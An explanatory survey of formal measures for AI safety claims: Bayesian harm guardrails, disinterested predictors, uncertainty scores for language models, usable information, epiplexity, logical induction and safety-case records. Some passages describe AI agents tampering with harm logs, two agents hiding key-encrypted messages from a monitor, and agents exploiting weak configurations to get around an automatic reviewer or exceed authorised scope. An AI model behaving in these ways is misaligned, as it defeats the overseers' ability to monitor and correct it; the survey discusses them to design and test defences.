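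Real instruments have noise, so this result covers many models in science and engineering. It does not give a way to compute the noiseless answer, even by making the noise smaller and smaller. No algorithm can determine in general how small the noise must be for a required accuracy, because that depends on how late the relevant programs stop.

For observations made of discrete symbols, such as text and system logs, the posterior is computable as long as the observation has a positive probability. One method generates simulated cases and keeps those that match the observation. The number of simulations it needs grows quickly as the observation becomes less probable. If the observation is a particular string of 100 random bits, the method needs about 10³⁰ simulations for each match. For most AI systems, then, the practical obstacle is the amount of computation required.

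### Blocking actions under plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a program that checks each of an agent's intended actions and blocks it if the probability of harm may be too high. The guardrail considers a set of hypotheses that each give a probability of harm. One of them is correct, but nobody knows which, so the guardrail uses the highest probability given by any hypothesis that remains plausible. A majority vote could overrule the correct hypothesis. Using the highest probability from the whole set would be safe, but in a large set, some hypothesis will give a high probability of harm for almost any action.

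The bound rests on the fact that, whatever the data so far, the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior is not expected to rise. Bad luck can still lower the posterior for a while. But a positive quantity that is never expected to rise has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So if the true hypothesis has prior probability p, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δp, however long the system runs.

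The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and applies a cut-off α. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the sum of its own weight and the weights of all those ranked above it. That sum never exceeds 1, so if α is below δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true hypothesis at all times, and the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it keeps is an upper bound on the real one for every proposed action. This holds even if the observations are not independent.

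A simpler rule works for independent observations from a fixed source. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, then uses the hypothesis with the largest product. After enough observations, that hypothesis never understates the real probability of harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough in general, so a user can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

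### Three hypotheses about one action

Suppose three hypotheses about an agent remain, with posterior weights of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. Under them, the proposed action causes harm with probability 0.001, 0.01 and 0.9. The rules give very different answers:

| Rule | Hypotheses that count | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | all three | 0.0215 |
| Worst case, dropping weights below 5 per cent of the top weight | first two | 0.01 |
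| Worst case, dropping weights below 2 per cent of the top weight | all three | 0.9 |
| Worst case, running-total rule with α = 0.05 | first two | 0.01 |
| Worst case, running-total rule with α = 0.02 | all three | 0.9 |
| Largest product of weight and harm | third | 0.9 |

The average is 0.0007 + 0.0028 + 0.018, so the least likely hypothesis contributes more than four-fifths of it. If the limit on the probability of harm were 5 per cent, the average and the 5 per cent cut-offs would allow the action, and the other rules would block it.

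A cut-off relative to the top weight is easier to explain than the running-total rule. The two rules agree here at 5 and at 2 per cent, but they can differ in between. At 2.5 per cent, the top-weight rule keeps every hypothesis with a weight of at least 0.0175, which includes the third. The running-total rule drops the third hypothesis because the running total at that point is 1, so the minimum weight is 0.025.

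The theorem also limits which cut-offs have a guarantee. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05, and the cut-off α must be less than 0.05 times the prior probability of the truth. A cut-off of 0.02 requires a prior above 0.4. A cut-off of 0.05 would require a prior above 1, which is impossible, so the theorem gives no 95 per cent guarantee for the reassuring figure of 0.01 under any prior.

If we can say only that the true hypothesis had a prior of at least 0.1, α must be below 0.005. The set of plausible hypotheses may then be larger, but its size is still bounded. With a top weight of 0.70 and α at 0.005, it has at most 72 members.

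Whether to use the average or the worst case depends on what the claim is about. The average is the right probability for someone who trusts the prior and the list of hypotheses. Over many situations like this one, about 2 per cent of the actions would be very dangerous. The worst case bounds the probability of harm in the agent's actual situation. That probability is 0.9 if the third hypothesis is true.

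### Testing the guardrail, and what it leaves open

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten levers, and a hidden string of ten bits determines how well each lever rewards it. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. There are 1,024 possible strings, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly. Since all the strings have the same prior probability, 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000.

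The experiment ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail given the hidden string allowed many deaths when the limit was a 10 per cent chance of harm per action, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

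For larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate was at or above the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of those successes came from fairly safe actions. When an action had a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. A high success rate over all actions can therefore hide failures on dangerous actions, which matter most for safety claims.

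The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list with a positive prior, that the posterior is exact, and that someone has defined harm. The definition can fail subtly because "harm occurred" and "the log recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the log works, so no amount of such data favours the first over the second. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both hypotheses. If the "harm occurred" hypothesis counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering.

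For realistic systems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for a plausible hypothesis under which the action is dangerous. They leave open how to correct for the networks' errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them. Finding a dangerous hypothesis with enough weight is a good reason to block the action. However, an incomplete search may miss one, so its result is only a lower bound on the worst plausible harm and may make a dangerous action look safe.

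### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider how to train such a network. Their design, called Scientist AI, would answer questions about the world with probabilities as close as possible to a Bayesian posterior. They call the network disinterested because nothing in its training rewards it for what happens after it answers.

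The training data would separate facts from claims. Direct measurements and proved theorems would enter as facts. Ordinary text would enter as a record that someone said something, such as "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", and the network would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to keep the network from just imitating what people write, including their goals and deceptions.

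A guardrail uses the network's own predictions to decide whether to release an answer. It compares the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of a specified harm if the answer is released with the log-odds if it is withheld. Unlike the 2024 guardrail, it uses the average over hypotheses. In the three-hypothesis example, an exact predictor would give a harm probability of 0.0215 if the answer were released. If the probability were 0.001 with the answer withheld, releasing it would raise the log-odds by about 3.1, and the guardrail would withhold it at any trigger level below that. An improbable but dangerous hypothesis can therefore still block an answer if it raises the average enough.

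The main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous network. A network counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen amount, as judged by the exact posterior. Sort all possible networks into narrow bands by their loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the weights are random, and suppose training never multiplies the share in any band by more than C. Then at every stage of training

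probability of a dangerous network ≤ C · R

The bound holds because the dangerous share of each band is at most C times R, so the average over the bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Everything therefore depends on why C and R should be small, and the design asks several things of training for this reason:

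- The loss reaches its minimum only when the network's answers match the posterior exactly.
- No part of training rewards a network for the consequences of its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes in the world, and it excludes choosing between saved versions by how well they did after release.
- Training treats two networks alike if they differ only by a swap of future events that the prior can't tell apart.
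- Questions about the specified harm make up a meaningful share of the training questions.

Only the limit on C is a premise of the proof. The argument doesn't cover today's chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's approval of their answers, which breaks the second condition. Bengio and colleagues don't intend to start from an existing language model, except in experiments.

They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that could seriously damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each. If 1 per cent of networks made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

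However, the errors may not be independent. A network that underestimates the harm of slow manipulation could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, and then the share might be close to 1 per cent. An appendix notes a similar problem, which is that the estimate of R fails if dangerous errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. Nobody yet knows how often real training produces such shared errors.

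The paper acknowledges that neither C nor R is directly computable in practice. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it. Sampling is especially hard in the low-loss bands, where it matters most, because ordinary sampling of random weights would almost never produce a network with a loss as low as a trained one's.

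Even a network that matched the posterior exactly might not be safe, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time and many small increases in risk can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added, the total would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The safety argument needs a separate assumption that the exact posterior, used with the guardrail for the whole deployment, stays within the limit. The argument also doesn't cover misuse or harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

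Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. If the network approaches the posterior as training continues, and the posterior with its guardrail is safe, then the network becomes safe in the limit. To use this result at a particular point in training, a developer would have to know how far the network still was from the posterior. For example, if the distance were at most 0.005, an answer below 0.045 would show that the posterior was below 0.05. But the paper leaves measuring that distance to future work.

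### Splitting uncertainty in two

Nobody can calculate an exact posterior for a large language model, so developers use scores that are supposed to rise when an answer is likely to be wrong. Many of these scores rely on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part inherent in the process, which no amount of data removes, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data could in principle remove. For example, repeated tosses can reduce epistemic uncertainty about whether a coin is fair, but they leave the aleatoric uncertainty about how a fair coin will land next.

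The usual way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty uses an ensemble of models trained separately for the same task. The entropy of their average prediction measures the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of their individual predictions serves as the aleatoric part. The difference, a mutual information, measures how much the models disagree and serves as the epistemic part.

Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models give 0.5, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit but the disagreement is zero, as it should be if the answer depends on a fair coin toss.

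Now suppose both models give 0.99 to a false answer. The total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits and the disagreement is zero. The same would be true of a hundred models that had learned the same mistake from the same data. Disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but agreement is evidence that the models are right only if there is reason to expect them to make different mistakes. Butler and Finelli made much the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs.

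### Scores for language models

Training several large models is expensive, so most uncertainty scores for language models use repeated answers from one model. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such score, semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, so differences in wording don't add to the measured uncertainty.

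The entropy depends on which answers are grouped as having the same meaning. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, asked Llama-2-7B to classify a news item about canoeists and collected 24 answers. Eighteen were the correct label, "Sports", three were "Olympics", and "Athletics", "Entertainment" and "Other" appeared once each. The entropy is 1.26 bits if every label counts as a separate meaning, and 0.50 bits if a judge groups "Olympics" and "Athletics" with "Sports".

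Jesson and colleagues take a more explicitly Bayesian approach to estimating how often a model hallucinates. They give the model some worked examples and a new question, and treat its answers as draws from the predictions of an unknown Bayesian model. The model then generates many further examples, as if more data had arrived, and they check whether answers based on the original examples are still likely given the longer list. If they often aren't, the original examples left the task uncertain, and the estimated hallucination rate is high. The estimates were close to the true rate on artificial data and to the observed error rate on language tasks with Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models.

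This avoids calculating a posterior over hypotheses, but it assumes that the model's predictions approximate those of some Bayesian model. Jesson and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues found several cases where this assumption fails, but they reply that those tests are very strict and that the approach is still useful in practice. Their experiments support this reply for the tasks they tried. However, the extra examples come from the model itself, so a model with a consistent false belief will probably generate examples that agree with that belief. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the error rate.

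A user can also ask a model how confident it is. The model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, the model is right on 80 per cent of the questions where it states 80 per cent confidence. Calibration alone doesn't make these answers useful. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

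Conformal prediction returns a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the correct one. Suppose a developer has 999 multiple-choice questions with known answers and records the probability that the model gives to each correct answer. The developer sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 950th as a cut-off. For a new question, the method returns every option with a probability at or above the cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the 999, the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 95 per cent. This holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets.

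The 95 per cent is an average over questions. A method could be right on every ordinary question but only half the questions in a dangerous category that makes up a tenth of the total, and still reach 95 per cent. The guarantee also no longer holds if users ask different kinds of question. Goring and colleagues add that conformal prediction doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so a large set may mean that the model lacks knowledge or that the question has no clear answer.

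### Whether the scores predict errors

Researchers often summarise an uncertainty score by the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. This chance is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. Despite this improvement, semantic entropy still put about a fifth of such pairs in the wrong order.

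Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *The Illusion of Certainty*, where they tested uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions, which have several reasonable answers. Scores that worked well on unambiguous questions performed almost at random on these, whether they were based on a model's predictions, its internal activations or ensembles. This drop makes sense for semantic entropy, because a model that knows all the reasonable answers may give varied replies, just like one that is guessing.

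Models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of very difficult academic questions. The models in the original comparison answered few questions correctly but were usually confident, with calibration errors above 70 per cent. The test exaggerates the problem because it excludes questions that leading models could answer when it was compiled, which leaves a disproportionate number on which those models were confidently wrong. The figures describe models from around the start of 2025 and do not show how well newer ones are calibrated.

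Goring and colleagues (2026) tested a measure of uncertainty for regression, where a model predicts a number. The measure is the size of the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability. They use it partly because entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, which makes it hard to interpret as an amount of uncertainty. For example, a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5 has an entropy of −1 bit. When a model could decline its most uncertain predictions, their measure compared well with variance and entropy. These experiments don't show how it would perform on language models.

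### Whether they measure epistemic uncertainty

An uncertainty score can help predict errors even if it doesn't measure what its name suggests. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the usual split of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts doesn't behave as a measure of ignorance should. Suppose we know nothing about a coin, so that every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The epistemic part is only 0.28 bits. If we instead know that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, we have ruled out almost every possibility, yet the epistemic part more than triples to 1 bit.

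Supporters can reply that the score measures how much we expect to learn about the coin from the next toss. We would learn everything about the second coin from one toss and very little about the first, so the second should score higher. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They find that such scores can be poor estimates of what people say they measure, but can still help in choosing which data to collect. This is a good defence of the scores, but it does not support a safety claim that treats a low score as evidence of knowledge.

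Goring and colleagues measure the epistemic part by how widely the learner spreads its probability over the possible settings of the model, rather than calculating it as a remainder. They accept that this is subjective, so two equally confident learners have the same epistemic uncertainty even if one is wrong. Two models that share a confident error would still get a low score. Any score calculated only from a model's own probabilities has this limitation, because those probabilities don't show whether the model is right.

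A developer can supply the missing evidence by comparing the model's answers with known ones. The developer might choose a cut-off for semantic entropy on one set of questions and apply it to a new set from the same source. Suppose 2,000 of the new answers fall below the cut-off and 10 of them are wrong. The developer can then say with 95 per cent confidence, using the same calculation as for other failure rates, that fewer than 0.9 per cent of such answers are wrong. This claim holds regardless of what semantic entropy measures, but if the questions, the model or the way the system groups answers changes, the developer has to measure the error rate again.

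## Measures defined for an observer with limited computation

Often nobody can bound the error in an approximation to an ideal measure. The alternative is to define the measure for an observer with a stated amount of computing power. Usable information and epiplexity measure the information in data this way, and logical induction does something similar for the probabilities of mathematical statements.

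### Usable information

Suppose a general tosses a coin to decide whether to attack or retreat. He creates a new key pair for a public-key cipher, encrypts the decision with random padding, and sends it. The enemy intercepts the encrypted message and the public key. An enemy with ordinary computers can do little better than guess the decision, but one with unlimited computation could work out the private key and read it, so the interception carries the full 1 bit of Shannon information about the decision.

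Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that reflects the second enemy's position. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to an observer. A rule f takes an observation x, or no observation, and gives a probability to each possible outcome y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve:

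H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If the set of rules V contains every possible rule, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, which is 1 bit for the intercepted message. If the best rule in V gives the right decision with probability 0.501, the usable information is about 0.000003 bits. Decrypting the message raises the usable information to 1 bit. Processing data can therefore increase its usable information about something else, although it can never increase the Shannon information.

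Usable information is also easier to estimate. McAllester and Stratos's ceiling on mutual information doesn't apply, because the observer can't exploit patterns outside V. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that depends on how flexible the rules in V are. For linear rules with small weights, and inputs and outputs of length at most 1, their bound implies that a million samples are enough to estimate usable information to within about 0.035 nats with 95 per cent confidence.

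This guarantee assumes that the assessor finds the best rule in V for the sample. That is feasible for linear rules, but training a neural network may stop at a poor rule. The assessor then overestimates the remaining uncertainty and underestimates a leak of private data.

A narrow V can also miss information that a slightly broader set of predictors could easily extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a network's internal representation may contain a lot of information in a highly nonlinear form, but little that a restricted predictor can use. For example, suppose a network stores a secret bit as two bits, each random on its own, that differ exactly when the secret is 1. A linear rule can't extract any information about the secret from these two bits, but a network with a few units can recover it completely. An auditor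 who searches a model's activations only with linear rules may therefore miss information that a small nonlinear network could extract.

The measure also describes the best rule in V rather than the system in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that both have 1 bit of usable information, although one never makes a mistake and the other is wrong half the time.

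Limiting only the running time of the rules in V causes a problem if the general uses the same key pair for every message. V then includes a fast rule with the private key built into it, so the usable information is 1 bit, even if finding that rule would take more than a trillion years. The original example avoids this because each message has a new key. The definition of V therefore has to specify what the observer can discover as well as what the observer can run.

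### Epiplexity

A dataset can be hard to predict because it is random or because it has a structure that takes a lot of learning. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two for an observer with limited time. For a time limit T, they consider all programs P that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any possible dataset and draw random samples. P\* is the program that minimises

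|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X with the program's help. The epiplexity S_T is the first term for P\*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T is the second.

Suppose the data consist of a million bits and only three programs are fast enough:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits to encode the data | Total |
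|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 900,000 | 900,100 |
| B | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 |
| C | 300,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 |

Program B has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000 bits. A longer time limit might allow a slow program of 2,000 bits that leaves only 10,000 bits to encode. The lowest total can't increase as the limit rises, but the epiplexity can go up or down.

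A record of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since no program improves on giving every string the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator also has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer whose running time is polynomial in the length of the seed. The encrypted gigabyte of zeros, whose Kolmogorov complexity is under 10 kilobytes, would therefore have a time-bounded entropy of nearly a gigabyte. These figures differ because time-bounded entropy is calculated here with a random key, so one program has to do well on average over all keys, whereas the shortest program for a single file can contain its key.

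Finzi and colleagues object that the definition of usable information limits the time to run a rule but ignores the time to find it. Their practical estimates count training time, but their formal definition doesn't, because P\* may contain any constant that is worth its length, including a private key that the same source uses for every message. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly describes epiplexity as a "static, in-principle quantity" that doesn't depend on how anyone actually learns.

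For a known distribution over strings of a fixed length, the epiplexity is computable. The total for P\* can't exceed the length of the data by more than a constant, so P\* must be in a finite list of programs. But for a million bits of data the list has around 2^1,000,000 entries, so the change of definition makes the quantity computable in principle but not in practice.

### Estimates from training runs

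Since nobody can search all the programs, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and treat each training run as a program that produces the final network. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is 3 million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for simple data, because it falls at once.

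Like the estimates of memorisation, this is a difference between two code lengths, so it isn't a guaranteed bound, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. Their more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to tell the student which samples to use, which produces an explicit program with a known running time. This method usually gives a figure several times smaller than the area and takes 2 to 10 times as long.

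An explicit program bounds only the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Someone who found only program A in the table would report an epiplexity of 100 bits, when the true value is 50,000 bits. A low estimate may mean that the data contain little structure or that training failed to find it.

In one experiment, a transformer was trained on cellular automata, in which a fixed rule updated a row of 64 black or white cells 48 times. It had to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, it learned the task almost at once. With rule 54 it kept improving, which gave a high epiplexity. With rule 30 it made no progress, so the estimate was maximal entropy and no epiplexity. But a few lines of code can apply rule 30 exactly with about 3,000 cell updates per example, which is far less work than the transformer did. The estimate therefore describes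 what that kind of network learned from that training, and it greatly overstates the entropy for an observer who can run any program in the same time.

Finzi and colleagues observed a similar reversal with rule 54. A model that worked through the steps one at a time did better above a certain amount of compute, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. They expect this to be rare for natural data.

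The results on natural data are more useful for choosing training data than for safety claims:

- With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images counted as random.
- Chess games written with the final position first had a higher epiplexity than the same games with the moves first. Models trained on the first format were equally good at chess puzzles and better at judging who was ahead.
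- An existing method for selecting training text, tested on models with 1.3 billion parameters, raised both the estimated epiplexity and the average score on seven other tasks.

The last two results are single comparisons, so they give only modest evidence that epiplexity predicts how well learning transfers. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task. They prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the length of the data, which is far slower than the growth they estimate for natural data.

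Later papers mostly adopt the idea without testing it, but some show its limits. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code, so the value depends on what the observer already knows as well as on its computing power. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" for a different quantity, the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment. Anyone making a claim about epiplexity should specify which definition they use.

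### Probabilities for unproved statements

Limited computation also leaves people uncertain about facts that follow from what they know. A developer may have an agent's complete code and a particular input, and still not know whether the agent will delete a file, because running the agent would take too long. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every true statement about a finite computation follows from basic arithmetic, so anyone certain of basic arithmetic must give that statement a probability of 1.

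Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, assign probabilities to such statements with an imaginary stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. The market works as follows:

1. A theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements every day.
2. Traders, which are computer programs, decide how many shares to buy or sell at each possible price. On day n, a trader's running time may be at most some fixed polynomial in n.
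3. The algorithm limits how much each trader can lose and combines the trades into those of one large trader. It takes more traders into account each day.
4. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from its trades on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The gains in step 4 add up to less than $1 over all time. For example, if the combined trader buys 10 × (0.7 − p) shares in a statement at price p, the search can choose a price of 70 cents, where the trader doesn't trade and so can't gain. Suitable prices always exist because the amounts traded must change smoothly with the price. Without this condition, a trader could profit at any price from the statement "this statement's price is below 50 cents" by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above.

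The result satisfies Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction criterion, which requires that no trader of this kind can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The value of a trader's shares depends on which combinations of truth values the proved statements still allow. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares in one statement at 20 cents and 10 in another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the theorem prover shows that at least one of the statements is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if it never proves either one individually. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would price the chance that a statement is provable rather than true.

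### What the market guarantees, and when

Each price converges, because a trader could otherwise profit forever by buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every disprovable one.

Market prices can also reflect patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For each input n, running the program proves the statement "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2", but this may take an enormous time. The price of the nth statement on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. If it were some fixed amount below $1 on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying these shares and collecting $1 for each when the proofs arrived. Similarly, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is 7" approaches 10 cents.

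A safety claim needs a probability that is reliable today, and none of these theorems provides one. They guarantee that the price comes within any chosen margin of the correct value after some day N, but they put no upper bound on N. Someone could replace the prices on the first billion days with arbitrary numbers, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. A price of 1 cent today for "this agent deletes a file on this input" is therefore compatible with the statement being true or false.

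No algorithm can calculate in general how long to wait for a price to get close to its final value. If one could, we could run the market until each price was within 10 cents of its final value. Every provable statement would then cost at least 90 cents and every disprovable one at most 10, so the prices would separate the two. But no algorithm can separate all the provable statements of arithmetic from all the disprovable ones. Each day's price is computable, while the final price is in general only limit computable.

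The guarantee about patterns also concerns long sequences of statements, so it gives little assurance about any single statement. The construction is extremely slow because it finds prices by trying one set after another. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The account does show that reasonable beliefs about unproved mathematics are possible in principle. A developer who wants to rely on such beliefs still needs a method whose error is bounded at a known time, or a proof of the statement.

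### Assurance against a stated observer

Measures defined for a limited observer can mislead in a safety claim because the observer who matters may be able to extract more information than the one in the definition. Suppose two AI agents share a secret key and exchange messages that look like random padding. A monitor without the key can extract almost no usable information from the messages, but the other agent can read them in full. The low value is correct for the monitor, but it doesn't show that the messages are harmless.

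Adding rules to V can lower the remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y | X), but never raise it. If a developer claims that an attacker can't learn a secret, a value calculated for an observer weaker than the attacker can therefore make the secret look safer than it is. But if the developer claims that a monitor can read some fact from a model's activations, success with a small set of rules is enough, because any monitor that also has those rules can do at least as well.

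Usable information can fall as an observer becomes more capable. Suppose an event happens 90 per cent of the time, and a crude observer can express only certainty or a fifty-fifty guess. Without a clue, this observer's uncertainty is 1 bit, and a decisive clue removes all of it, providing 1 bit of usable information. An observer who can also say "90 per cent" starts with only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the same clue provides only 0.47 bits. A claim about secrecy is therefore clearer if it states the remaining uncertainty rather than the usable information.

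Defenders of these measures can reply that assurance is always relative to a stated capability. Xu and colleagues recall that modern cryptography began with Shannon's observation that perfect secrecy is essentially impossible against an adversary with unlimited computation. Cryptographers responded by assuming that the adversary's computation is limited. People accept ciphers that a computer with unlimited power could break, and a measure that treated encrypted and unencrypted files alike would be useless to a bank.

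This reply is right in principle, but cryptographers also leave a very large margin. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to go through all 128-bit keys, and one a million times faster would still need 11 million years. Finzi and colleagues' direct measurements on text used a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the roughly 10²⁵ they estimate for training Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024. Structure that can't be detected with the smaller budget could therefore be easy to detect with the larger one.

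Cryptographers also have reasons to think that no shortcut exists. Experts have attacked the main ciphers for decades, and for some systems a proof shows that breaking them would solve a well-studied mathematical problem. Their security still depends on unproved assumptions. A developer who tries and fails to find a secret in a model's outputs by training a few networks has much weaker evidence that no shortcut exists, because someone else may succeed with a better method and no extra computing power.

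The stated capability also has to cover the whole period in which the secret matters. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an attacker can keep a copy and try again with every new generation of computers. "Polynomial time" describes how running time grows with the size of the problem and sets no limit for a single file. A usable claim would instead name a number of operations, the information the observer starts with and a date.

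## Writing the claim and its evidence into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. The top-level claim is broad, such as "this agent is safe enough for office work". Narrower claims support it, and measurements, proofs or expert judgements support those. Many of the narrower claims are threshold claims, and a reader can check them only if the developer has recorded how it reached them.

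### What to record with each claim

The record for a threshold claim needs six entries:

- the quantity, defined exactly enough that two people would measure the same thing
- the surrogate used in its place, if there is one
- the side on which the surrogate errs, or a statement that nobody knows
- the assumptions
- the data or the computation
- the observations that would overturn the claim

The last entry is easy to leave out because a developer gains little from publishing it. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview does include a section on observations that could change the company's assessment.

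The record can also include one of Alzahrani's four verdicts: supported, unsupported, unresolved or not evaluated. He warns against reading "unresolved" as a weak form of "supported". His investment agent example shows how a narrow test can leave a claim unresolved. When the evaluation allowed only two portfolios, perfect knowledge of the market's hidden state improved the agent's score by 0.07 ± 0.08. When it allowed a different portfolio for each state, the improvement was 0.28 ± 0.08. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the knowledge was worthless.

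### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that "in one million deployed tasks the agent exceeds its authorised scope fewer than ten times". The claim is about a future count, which depends partly on luck. If tasks are independent and the true rate is ten per million, the chance of fewer than ten is only 46 per cent. The rate must be at most 5.4 per million for that chance to reach 95 per cent.

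The developer also has to define "exceeds". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of what agents do after an automatic reviewer rejects an action. An agent can stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a weak configuration to get around the reviewer. OpenAI counts the last two as failures. A developer who counted only the exploits could report a much lower failure rate for the same agent.

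Once the definition is fixed and each task has a time limit, the quantity is computable. The obstacle is missing data, since nobody has seen the future tasks.

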